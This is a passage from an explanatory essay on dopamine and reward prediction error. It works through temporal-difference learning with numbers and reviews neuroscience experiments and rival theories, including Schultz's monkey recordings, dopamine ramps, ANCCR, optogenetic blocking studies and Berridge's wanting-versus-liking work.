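Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The light already has a strength of 1, so the sound gains 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. In a rat with no earlier training, light and sound would each gain 0.5 on the first trial. If the experimenter doubles the food when introducing the sound, there is an error again and the rat should learn about the sound. Experiments confirm that changing the amount of food can restore learning, but Dudhabhate and Costa note that changing only its sensory properties can too. A rule based only on how good the food is doesn't easily explain this, because a new flavour might be worth as much as the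 old one.

To predict what a neuron should do from one moment to the next, researchers use the error from temporal-difference (TD) learning:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The error, $\delta$ (delta), is any reward that has just arrived, $r$, plus the discounted prediction for the animal's new situation, $V(s')$, minus the old prediction, $V(s)$. The learner then adds $\alpha$ times the error to $V(s)$.

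Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and is followed by one unit of juice. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The animal can't predict the light, so the moment before it is worth 0. The moment after the juice is also worth 0. On the first trial the light has no value yet, so the error when it comes on is 0. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the light to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5, because the animal has moved from a moment worth 0 to one worth 0.5. The error at the juice falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

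| Trial | Value of light beforehand | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | Value of light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Fully trained, juice given | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully trained, juice withheld | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

With training, the positive error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice does not come, a negative error occurs at the time it was due.

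A learner that expects juice at a particular time must also track how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues gave each moment after the light its own adjustable prediction. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain could represent a cue this way, and critics have repeatedly raised this weakness since.

### The result of 1997

The recordings came from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below normal at the time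 the juice would have come, more than a second after the light and with no other cue in between.

These three patterns match the first, fourth and fifth rows of the table. Schultz and colleagues reported that each kind of response occurred in most but not all dopamine neurons, between 55 and 80 per cent.

The neurons responded similarly to a small piece of apple and a drop of juice, but they did not produce the same bursts to a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth. The burst returned when a fully expected drop of juice arrived half a second early or late. When the juice was late, the neurons' firing also dipped at the time it usually arrived.

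The size of the response also varies with the size of the error, according to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. Dips are harder to measure than bursts because a neuron that normally fires only a few times a second can increase its firing rate much more than it can decrease it. Researchers therefore have to measure how long a dip lasts as well as how deep it is. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that the signal follows a reward's value to the animal, which falls with delay, more closely than the reward's physical size.

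This is one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites 24 monkey studies that support it, and Dudhabhate and Costa list further replications in other species, including people, with other tasks and other ways of measuring dopamine. But they note that the dopamine signal mostly looks like simple TD when a simple TD model can solve the task, and that discrepancies appear when animals do something more complicated. Many replications in simple tasks are therefore weaker support than they sound.

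Even in simple tasks, the response to the juice doesn't always disappear. Luke Coddington, who studies learning in mice, told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that experiments typically still find a substantial response to a reward the animal has good reason to expect (*Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*). He and Joshua Dudman take this as a sign that dopamine sets the rate of learning. A defender of the prediction-error theory could reply that animals judge time imperfectly, so even a familiar reward arrives slightly earlier or later than expected.

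### Dopamine that climbs towards a reward

In 2013, Mark Howe and colleagues found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose gradually as animals approached a reward that they fully expected. In a fully trained animal, dopamine should have jumped at the cue and then stayed level until the reward.

TD learning doesn't predict this. An animal's expectations do rise as it gets closer to the reward, but the discount cancels the rise. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the last place before the reward is worth 1, the place before that is worth 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Moving from the third of these to the second gives an error of (0.9 × 0.9) − 0.81 = 0, because the animal is getting closer at the rate it expected.

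Some researchers concluded that dopamine signals value itself. Vijay Namboodiri, who has proposed a rival theory, explains in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* why a lasting ramp is a problem for the original model. A positive error near the end of the path raises the prediction for that place, so the error is smaller on the next trial. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error halves on every trial until the ramp disappears. The original model can therefore explain a ramp in a well-trained animal only if something keeps the predictions from settling.

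Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed in 2014 that the animal's estimate of value rises more steeply than the discount allows for. If the animal values three successive places at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the discount is 0.9, the errors between them are (0.9 × 0.5) − 0.25 = 0.2 and (0.9 × 1) − 0.5 = 0.4, so they ramp up. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward tweak to the classical model. Namboodiri is less impressed by the modified models, because they need biased estimates of value and a separate process that keeps correcting those estimates, whereas in the original theory the error simply improved them.

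Uncertainty about location may partly explain the ramps. Farrell, Lak and Saleem (2022), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, imaged dopamine neurons while mice learned to run along a virtual corridor for a reward, and saw both short bursts and ramps. A model that learned the value of each action while inferring its position in the corridor produced prediction errors of both shapes. The model also predicted that performance would be better after a ramp, as it was in the mice. This makes it more plausible that the ramps contribute to learning, although closer attention might cause both larger ramps and better performance afterwards.

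Gazeta.ru's *Ученые разгадали одну из давних загадок человеческого мозга* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a model published in *eLife* in which ramps arise from two systems that learn at different speeds. A slow system in the basal ganglia, the group of deep structures that includes the striatum, stores the value of situations. A fast system in the frontal cortex builds a map and works out values from it. One can picture the fast system supplying $V(s')$ in the equation and the slow one supplying $V(s)$. If the slow system has learned only half of each value, the error at every place is half the correct value, so the error grows with the value as the animal approaches the reward.

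This ramp flattens with long training, as the stored values catch up, so the model doesn't require a permanent error. The model also correctly predicts that changing the reward immediately alters dopamine along every route to it. A purely model-free learner would have to travel each route again to learn the new value. If the model is right, we should expect ramps in an animal that both plans and forms habits, but a ramp that never fades would count against it.

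### Neurons that follow movement and cues

The neurons are also more varied than a single error signal would suggest. Ben Engelhard recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area while mice navigated a virtual maze, and consulted Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton. Daw told The Transmitter that he had thought it obvious that a simple prediction-error model would explain the data, but some neurons responded to things the mouse saw, and others to its movements or to cognitive parts of the task. Engelhard, Daw and their colleagues published the result in 2019, and Daw now finds it ludicrous to think such a simple model could have covered everything the mice were doing.

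Barter, Li and colleagues (2015) had reported earlier signs of this in *Beyond reward prediction errors*. They filmed freely moving mice while recording from the substantia nigra, a neighbouring part of the midbrain. The dopamine neurons fired bursts after cues and rewards, as usual, but Barter and colleagues thought the mice's movements could explain the activity. Individual neurons followed velocity or acceleration in one of four directions, and the left side of the brain had more neurons for rightward movement. An animal usually moves when it sees a promising cue or gets food, so researchers who don't measure movement can easily mistake one kind of signal for the other. Early monkey experiments kept the animal's head still, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

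Lee, Mattar and colleagues (2019), in *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, tested whether apparent movement signals are prediction errors about particular actions. A neuron might fire when a mouse turns left, for example, because the expected reward for turning left has just risen. They studied neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum (DMS) and separated the effect of the mouse's choice from the effect of the prediction error on each trial. The side the mouse chose still affected the neurons' activity in a way the error couldn't account for, so they rejected this explanation.

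Dopamine activity reflects prediction errors as well as movement. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* reports recordings from three regions of the striatum in mice that used odours to choose between two sides, one of which gave more water. These axon populations responded more to odours indicating the side with more water and to larger amounts of water, and less to water that the mouse expected. After a wrong choice, their activity fell once the usual time for the water had passed.

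Daw, Engelhard, Ilana Witten and their colleagues published a revised model in 2024 that tries to accommodate both facts. No dopamine neuron receives input from the whole brain, so each one computes its error from part of the information. Suppose a mouse's expectation of water is the sum of a part that depends on what it sees and a part that depends on where it is. A tower appears and raises the visual part by 0.3. A neuron that receives only visual input has an error of 0.3, while a neuron that receives only information about position has none. An experimenter would probably call the first a "visual" neuron. When unexpected water arrives, both neurons fire, and the population as a whole carries the ordinary prediction error.

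Dudman objects that this model fits the data only qualitatively. But it does explain how a population of neurons that seem so different could encode prediction errors, and it may suit the brain better than the original model. Schultz and colleagues worried in 1997 that an animal that represented its errors with a single number might learn the wrong behaviour, such as approaching food when it is thirsty.

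A similar problem is that some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, as Dudhabhate and Costa report. This resembles the finding that rats started learning again when their food changed. Dudhabhate and Costa also report that making one particular reward less attractive immediately reduces the dopamine response to it. Several groups have responded by giving the model parallel value functions, one for each kind of reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think other findings may rule out any theory in which the errors concern only value. For example, some learning depends on dopamine even when there is no reward.

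### Threat, novelty and song

Erin Calipari and her colleagues found that painful foot shocks also release dopamine, and that new stimuli release the most, The Transmitter reports. Shocks ought to silence dopamine neurons if the neurons signalled how much better things are than expected. In 2022 the team reported that dopamine tracks novelty, not errors in predicting reward. Others favour *salience*, an event's capacity to attract attention whether it is good or bad.

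Defenders of the prediction-error account knew some of this from the beginning. In experiments in the 1990s, monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to new stimuli, but usually for only a few presentations. They also responded to neutral stimuli that resembled a signal for reward. In a laboratory where most events lead to juice, a monkey might reasonably treat an unfamiliar light as a possible sign of juice until it learns otherwise. Schultz argued in 2013 that, with proper controls, punishment and salience activate dopamine neurons only to a limited extent. His review came before Calipari's experiments, so it can't settle what they measured.

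Part of the disagreement may come from recording in different parts of the brain. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, another laboratory found dopamine signals that respond to threats but not to reward. These signals seem to help mice learn to avoid danger. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, let thirsty mice look for water near a "monster" object and examined the dopamine projections to the tail and to the lower striatum. They conclude that both help a mouse weigh reward against threat. A signal that helps mice learn to avoid danger is still a reinforcement signal, so this evidence fits the learning claim quite well, but it doesn't fit the idea that all dopamine measures how good things are.

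Experiments on songbirds raise the question of what counts as reward. Jesse Goldberg and his colleagues found in 2016 that dopamine in a bird learning a song follows errors in its own performance, even though the bird receives no external reward for singing well. In a later experiment, they offered male birds water while a potential mate was responding to their song. The usual dopamine responses to water and to the male's own singing disappeared, and the neurons responded to the female's call instead. An experimenter who had defined reward as water would have concluded that these birds had no prediction errors. He could change the reward function to fit the results, but he would then have to show that the new function predicts something besides those results.

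### Errors in actions and in direction

Animals repeat actions that have been rewarded, and also actions they have simply done before. If a mouse has turned left at a certain sound a hundred times, it may turn left again out of habit. An *action prediction error* is the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. The first left turn is completely unexpected, so the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error falls to 0.5 on the second turn and 0.25 on the third. Each error strengthens the link between the sound and turning left. The calculation is similar to the one in the juice example, but here the link strengthens even without a reward.

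*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) reports that movement-related dopamine in the tail of the striatum behaved like an action prediction error in mice that had to tell sounds apart. Experiments that altered the signal supported the same interpretation. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, has said of a different rival theory that different algorithms can operate in different parts of the brain. Dopamine might likewise train value estimates in the nucleus accumbens and the repetition of actions in the tail of the striatum.

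An action prediction error strengthens the behaviour that preceded it, so it counts as a reward signal in the broad sense. On that definition, a mouse that turned left out of pure repetition would be learning from "reward" although nothing good had happened to it. It seems better to say that dopamine can shape behaviour in ways unrelated to reward. Some of an animal's habits, and perhaps some of a person's, would then be exceptions to every version of the claim that behaviour optimises reward.

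Dopamine may also signal errors in direction. *Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value* (Eleanor Brown and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that when mice navigating to a goal saw a visual cue, dopamine in the striatum rose if they were moving towards the goal and fell if they were moving away. The change was larger when they were moving faster. According to Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*, a republished press release, Brown and colleagues measured many regions of the striatum at once. The responses to direction and to the value of the cue overlapped, but they were strongest in different places and occurred at different times. Howe, who led the research, calls the direction signal a guidance signal.

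TD learning may nevertheless explain it. Suppose a mouse usually runs one step at a time towards a goal, past places worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with $\gamma$ = 0.9. At its usual pace, the error is zero. If it covers two steps in one moment, the error is (0.9 × 1) − 0.81 = 0.09. If it stops at the first place, the error is (0.9 × 0.81) − 0.81, or about −0.08, because it is making less progress than usual. According to 科学网's *纹状体多巴胺编码与值分离的轨迹误差* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of the paper, the error term of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm reproduced both signals when the algorithm received a mixture of sensory and movement information. Reproducing each signal required a different description of the mouse's situation, so both may come from one algorithm with two sets of inputs. Howe's group doesn't yet know whether the direction signal helps mice to learn, to steer, or both.

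### Learning by looking back

Namboodiri's alternative to TD learning starts with the example of someone who eats at a new restaurant and soon feels sick. She probably had no expectation about whether she would feel sick when she sat down. She learns by thinking back over the evening for a possible cause, and only then predicts that eating there again would make her sick. A TD learner would have had to make predictions from the first course onwards.

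His laboratory turned this into a theory called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In essence, an animal that has just experienced something meaningful checks what tends to come before it. Suppose that in one hour a mouse hears 20 tones and gets 10 drops of sugar water, and a tone comes shortly before every drop. Looking back from the sugar, the mouse finds a tone 10 times out of 10. It compares this with how often a tone precedes any ordinary moment. If tones are rare, the tone is a likely cause. If they are going off all the time, their presence before the sugar means little. To turn this into a prediction, the mouse needs to allow for how common each event is:

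$$\frac{10}{10} \times \frac{10 \text{ drops}}{20 \text{ tones}} = 0.5$$

Half of all tones lead to sugar. On this theory, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to look back at what came before it. In many tasks this signal resembles a prediction error, which would explain why both theories fit the classic recordings.

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues published eleven experiments comparing the two theories. In one, mice repeatedly received sugar without any cue. The classic model predicts that the dopamine response will shrink, because a mouse that keeps getting sugar in the same box comes to expect it there. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow, perhaps because the mouse has to learn how much the sugar matters. The response grew. ANCCR also predicted dopamine release better than the classic model did in the other experiments.

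Paton and his colleagues ran the same tests on other versions of TD learning and found that prediction errors could explain most of the data, though they had not yet published this when he spoke to The Transmitter. He thinks Namboodiri's group may have refuted "a model instance" but not the whole class of models. For example, a defender of TD learning might explain the sugar result by saying that as the mice got used to a strange taste, the reward $r$ rose faster than their expectations did.

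Namboodiri accepts that Paton has a point, but objects that defenders of TD use different versions for different experiments and that no single version captures all the results. Anyone who can choose how the animal divides up its situation, as well as the model's other settings, can fit almost any result. Modellers who infer a person's reward function from choices he has already made have the same freedom. Paton's reply is good only if a version he fixes in advance fits the results of new experiments.

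Namboodiri also thinks animals cannot keep a running clock for every cue that might lead to a reward, as the 1997 version requires. ANCCR avoids this requirement because the animal consults its memory only after something has happened. But the animal has to remember much of what happened and when.

Later tests have mostly supported a more sophisticated version of the prediction-error account. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) describes experiments in which Qian, Burrell and colleagues varied how reliably a cue went with reward. Dopamine followed prediction errors that depended on the animal's *belief state*, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the situations it might be in. The commentary interprets this result as reaffirming TD learning against recent challenges.

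Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, show what beliefs add. Five thirsty mice chose between two ports. The correct port gave water 75 per cent of the time and the other never did. After the mouse had earned between 7 and 23 rewards, the ports swapped without warning. An unrewarded poke could therefore be bad luck or the result of a swap. Suppose that a mouse is 90 per cent sure of the left port and gets nothing there. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

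$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{(0.9 \times 0.25) + (0.1 \times 1)} \approx 0.69$$

A second failure brings it down to about 0.36, and the mouse should switch. Real mice took about two and a half trials to do so. Models that update beliefs in this way fitted the mice's choices better than a simple learner that only adjusts stored values. They also matched dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens better than alternatives without such beliefs. But Qü and colleagues didn't include ANCCR in their comparison, so their result doesn't refute it.

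Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard has looked for the circuit that subtracts one reward prediction from the next. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers activated one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst of activity and, slightly later, a drop. If the input is a prediction of reward, the burst reflects the current prediction and the delayed drop subtracts the previous one, giving roughly $V(s') - V(s)$. Untrained mice showed the same response, so the ability to compute the difference seems to be there from the start.

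Daw told Mesa that this supports the standard model, while Namboodiri replied that it doesn't totally rule out ANCCR, which also involves comparing the present with the recent past. Costa wanted evidence that the circuit changes what mice choose. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024), Gershman, Assad and colleagues argue that the prediction-error theory is still useful. Gershman told The Transmitter that he would drop it "on a dime" if the evidence were compelling enough. At present the most defensible position seems to be that many dopamine neurons, especially those that project to the nucleus accumbens, carry something close to a TD error, and that others have different functions.

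### What the monkey was working for

The existence of such neurons supports the learning claim, because brains that learn from reward prediction errors need a signal of roughly this kind. But the neurons' firing can match an error without affecting what the animal does later. The equation also takes $r$ as given, and recordings don't show how the brain decides what counts as reward, which Daw says is still unclear.

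In 1997, Schultz and colleagues suggested that the signal might adjust an animal's predictions and habits for the future, or might steer its behaviour immediately. They cited a model of foraging in which a bee continues an action while the error is positive and picks a new one at random when it isn't. If dopamine works like this, an animal's behaviour follows the signal very closely. But bacteria find nutrients by a similar rule, and few people would say that a bacterium wants anything, let alone that it wants an internal signal more than food.

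A monkey that wanted only dopamine could also behave exactly like one that wanted juice. In the table of trials, the two errors always add up to 1 when the monkey gets its juice and to 0 when it doesn't, because with $\gamma$ = 1 the value of the light is added when the light comes on and subtracted when the juice is due, leaving only the value of the juice. A monkey that tried to get as many positive errors and as few negative ones as possible would therefore reach for the lever just as reliably as one that liked juice. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to produce the dopamine without the juice, or the juice without the dopamine, and see which one the animal works for.

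## Experiments that switch dopamine on, off or remove it

In 1954, long before the recordings from monkeys, James Olds and Peter Milner produced something like a reward signal without any ordinary reward. They implanted thin electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever. Pressing the lever sent a brief current through the electrode but brought no food or water. When the electrode was in the septal area, near the front of the brain, or in certain other places, the rats pressed the lever over and over. If the experimenters turned off the current, the rats soon stopped.

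Many psychologists at the time thought that rewards worked by relieving a need such as hunger. The current relieved no obvious need, yet the rats worked for it as they would for food. People began to call the places where it had this effect "pleasure centres". This made it seem that animals had been seeking activity in these centres all along, and that food was just the usual way of getting it. Later work suggested that dopamine was involved. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes how researchers disrupted self-stimulation by blocking dopamine, and how others discovered that addictive drugs release it.

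An electric current excites whatever lies near the electrode, so it can't show that dopamine neurons are responsible. *Optogenetics* is more selective. Researchers give chosen neurons a gene that makes them respond to light, then switch them on or off with light from an optical fibre. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that learned to press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons. Some kept pressing even when it also gave them a shock to the feet.

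Self-stimulation supports the learning claim better than the aim claim. A rat has to press the lever once, perhaps by accident, before it can find out what the lever does. The current may then strengthen pressing in the way Thorndike described, without the rat wanting or expecting anything. A mouse that keeps pressing despite shocks could be acting from a strong habit or a strong desire. Even if it does want the stimulation, it may have acquired that desire during the experiment, so the result doesn't show that it used to eat for the sake of dopamine.

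### Restoring blocked learning

Self-stimulation experiments also do not show whether dopamine strengthens behaviour by acting as a prediction error. Blocking, in which a rat learns little about a new cue because it already expects the reward, offers a way to test this. If dopamine acts as a prediction error, switching it on when the expected reward arrives should make the rat learn about the new cue.

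Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, trained rats for about two weeks to look for sugar water in a port whenever they heard a sound. For the next four days, they added a flashing lamp to the sound and kept the sugar water the same. In one group, they used light to activate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for a second each time the sugar water arrived. When they later presented the lamp alone, this group spent more time at the port than rats that had received the stimulation between trials, or rats whose dopamine neurons didn't respond to the stimulating light. The difference was clear on the first test trial, but over all three trials it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

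Steinberg and colleagues also tried to prevent rats from unlearning. They replaced the sugar water with plain water or nothing, and activated the rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar water was due. These rats kept visiting the port more than control rats did, and some of the difference remained a day later without stimulation. By contrast, when researchers briefly silenced rats' dopamine neurons as a reward arrived, the rats learned as though the reward had been worse than expected.

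Temporal-difference learning also predicts that the dopamine burst at a cue drives learning about whatever came before it. Once a bell reliably predicts food, a lamp that comes before the bell should become attractive too, even if no food follows on those trials. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, prevented this learning by suppressing dopamine at the start of the familiar cue, which plays the role of the bell. Even with dopamine suppressed, the familiar cue could still block learning about another cue, so the rats must still have expected the reward. In TD terms, suppressing the burst removed the error $\delta$ and left the prediction $V$ intact.

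The 1997 recordings had left open whether dopamine changes future behaviour or affects what the animal does immediately. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports an experiment in which mice chose between two sides to get water. The experimenters altered dopamine either when the mouse saw the stimulus or when it received the outcome. Altering it at the outcome affected what the mice learned, but altering it at the stimulus did not influence their choices. At least in this task, dopamine seems to have contributed more to learning than to the current choice.

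### An error or an extra reward

Stimulation could also restore blocked learning by making the sugar more rewarding. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and the stimulation adds 0.5. A rat that expected 1 gets 1.5, and it learns about the lamp because the reward is larger than expected. In that case, dopamine would be part of the reward and some other signal would drive the learning.

Steinberg and colleagues checked this by pairing stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water, and the rats didn't come to prefer that flavour. In *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error* (2022), Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues tested it more directly by stimulating the neurons during the original training as well as after adding the new cue. If stimulation adds worth, the first cue should come to predict 1.5. When the new cue is added, the rat would get the 1.5 it expects, so the error would be zero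 and the rat would learn nothing about the new cue. If stimulation acts as an error, the rat should still learn about the new cue, however often the stimulation has happened before.

Usypchuk and colleagues divided 36 rats into four groups. Rats that received stimulation with the food in both phases looked for food as much in response to the new cue as to an unblocked comparison cue. The other three groups showed ordinary blocking. In one of these, stimulation accompanied the food that followed the comparison cue, but the rats didn't respond to that cue any more strongly than other rats did. Usypchuk and colleagues concluded that stimulation had produced a prediction error without adding value. *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) in *Current Biology*, likewise reports that a new study has separated the two explanations and confirmed that stimulation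 acts as a prediction error.

To distinguish the two explanations, the test has to assume that stimulation largely overrides the neurons' own error. If stimulation instead added 0.5 to that error, the rat's prediction would rise to 1.5. A natural error of −0.5 would then cancel the stimulation, and both explanations would predict the same behaviour. The assumption is plausible because the light makes the neurons fire directly. But it also means that the stimulated signal never fades as the animal comes to expect it, unlike the error from a familiar food.

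Usypchuk and colleagues acknowledge that some dopamine neurons may signal reward itself, and that stimulation may act as a reward when an animal has to press a lever for it. So their result doesn't settle what Olds and Milner's rats were working for.

### Two types of cell and a subtraction

Uchida's laboratory found a circuit in mice that subtracts one prediction from the next and seems to need only two types of cell. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) trained mice without any natural reward. They followed an odour with stimulation of the dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens instead of with water. With training, the dopamine neurons' activity came to resemble TD errors. The stimulation had changed accumbens cells that carry the D1 dopamine receptor, and Mesa reports that these cells became more active when the mice smelled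 odours that predicted stimulation.

The two types of cell form a loop. The D1 cells carry a prediction, the dopamine neurons respond to changes in it, and the dopamine they release alters the D1 cells. If the initial excitation of the dopamine neurons has a weight of 0.9 and the delayed inhibition a weight of 1, they compute

$$0.9\,V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the TD error with $\gamma$ = 0.9, before any reward is added. With weaker excitation, $\gamma$ would be lower and the mouse would care less about later rewards. Campbell and colleagues suggest that this balance sets how steeply an animal discounts future rewards.

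In this training, Campbell and colleagues used a laser instead of water to trigger dopamine signals, and the circuit still learned to predict the laser. The circuit apparently learns from a dopamine signal whether or not the signal came from something good for the mouse. But the researchers measured the mice's facial movements, not their choices, so they didn't test whether a mouse would give up water for the laser.

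### Learning about cues that lead to nothing

In all these experiments, dopamine might simply attach a number to a cue, saying how much reward to expect. *Sensory preconditioning* can test whether it does more than this:

1. A rat experiences two neutral cues in order, such as a bell followed by a lamp, with no food.
2. The experimenter then follows the lamp with food, without the bell.
3. The experimenter presents the bell alone.

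Food never followed the bell, so a rat that goes to the food cup when it hears the bell must have connected the bell with the lamp in the first step. That connection is part of a model of the world, and learning it resembles the latent learning of Tolman's rats.

Researchers at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse combined this procedure with blocking. They first taught rats that cue A led to cue X, and then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Because A already predicted X, the rats had little reason to learn about C. On the trials with C, the researchers activated dopamine neurons for two seconds as X began. On other trials, they presented A with a different new cue, D, and activated the neurons two or three minutes after X had ended. After this training, they followed X with sugar pellets for the first time. When they then tested the cues alone, the rats went to the food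 cup more often for C than for D. Rats without light-sensitive neurons showed no difference.

A simple stored value might explain this result if the dopamine had made C generally attractive. To test this, the researchers made five of the rats ill straight after they ate the pellets, while another five ate the pellets and were made ill at different times. The first five then responded less to C. A stored value would not have changed until the rats had experienced C again. Instead, the rats seem to have expected those particular pellets when C came on, and to have lost interest because they no longer wanted them, though the test used only ten rats.

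In a second experiment, the same researchers silenced dopamine neurons as one neutral cue gave way to another. The rats learned less about that pair than about a pair presented while the neurons could fire normally. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) describes a version with no reward at any stage, in which a mild shock followed the second cue. Drugs that blocked either D1 or D2 receptors during the neutral pairings weakened what the rats learned from them.

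If dopamine contributes to this kind of learning, it should also respond to errors about neutral events. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in 14 rats while cue A led to B and cue C led to D, without food. At first, every cue triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The response faded with repetition, faster for B and D, which the other cues predicted. Costa and colleagues then reversed the order for another five rats. The response to B and D returned immediately, though both were familiar, so novelty alone can't explain it.

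Two papers count against the objection that unexpected cues are rewarding in themselves and that dopamine was signalling reward after all. Rats normally work to produce a cue that has acquired value. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, found that rats worked for cues that had come directly before food, but not for a preconditioned cue, even though such cues can send a rat to the food cup. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments with dopamine stimulation, some with reward and some without. In each, the earlier cue became linked to the event that followed it but did not acquire value.

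Rats also seem to need dopamine to learn about features of a reward other than its value. In *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced by changes in reward*, Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017) suppressed dopamine when rats received an unexpected flavour that was worth no more than the expected one. This prevented the rats from learning from the change, which they would otherwise have done.

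These findings mean that calling dopamine "the reward signal" could be misleading, because an animal may use dopamine to learn that the bell comes before the lamp as well as that the lamp comes before food. Like Tolman's maze experiments, they are evidence against the view that *all* learning depends on reward, but not against the learning claim.

### Dopamine as the rate of learning

Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman propose a more radical alternative, in which dopamine sets the rate of learning. On this account, another signal indicates whether the animal's behaviour is getting better or worse, and dopamine determines how much the behaviour changes in response.

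Suppose a mouse stops licking in advance and so collects its water later than usual, a performance error of −2. If dopamine sets the learning rate, the mouse's tendency to wait falls by 0.2 at a rate of 0.1 and by 1 at a rate of 0.5, so extra dopamine makes the mouse abandon its mistake sooner. If dopamine were a reward prediction error, extra dopamine would instead encourage whatever the mouse had just done, including the mistake.

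Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, studied thirsty mice that heard a tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended. The water came whatever the mice did, but over hundreds of trials they learned to collect it faster, partly by preparing for it and partly by reacting more quickly. Among nine mice, those with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first hundred trials ended up the slowest to collect it, so a bigger teaching signal evidently hadn't made them learn better. A computer model in which dopamine set the learning rate reproduced this pattern, and it performed worse when its dopamine-like signal instead supplied the error it learned from.

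Coddington and colleagues then activated the dopamine neurons, matching the strength of the stimulation to the mice's natural dopamine responses and triggering it according to what each mouse was doing. This link to behaviour matters because a higher learning rate should affect a mouse that is behaving well differently from one that is behaving badly, whereas an added prediction error should encourage both kinds of behaviour. They report several effects that their model had predicted but that don't fit value learning.

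Steinberg's rats are a problem for this account. When they got less reward than they expected, a higher learning rate should have made them give up on the port sooner, but they persisted. Coddington and colleagues could reply that Steinberg's stimulation was unnatural, and that a strong enough artificial signal might do things that ordinary dopamine doesn't. The stimulation lasted three seconds, while *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* puts the natural response at one or two tenths of a second.

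A study of rats also counts against the idea that dopamine sets the learning rate. In *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) found that rats learned at different rates depending on how uncertain they were, but dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core did not differ between fast and slow learning. Coddington's mice were new to their task, so dopamine might still set the rate early in training. But as a general account of dopamine in this region, prediction error fits more of the evidence.

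If the learning-rate account were right, an animal that maximised dopamine would learn faster from both failures and successes, so it would be odd to call the dopamine signal reward.

### Wanting without dopamine, and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied dopamine's role in pleasure. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something bitter. Human babies make similar faces. Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in rats' striatum. These rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still made the normal expressions of pleasure when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths.

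Geneticists have also bred mice that can't make dopamine. Without dopamine the mice hardly eat, so they can only survive if they're given a drug that temporarily restores it. But even when they have no dopamine, they drink more sugar water than plain water if they're offered both.

Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for *wanting* a reward, or feeling its pull, but not for *liking* it. People can also feel this pull towards a cue for the reward, or towards something they have decided to avoid.

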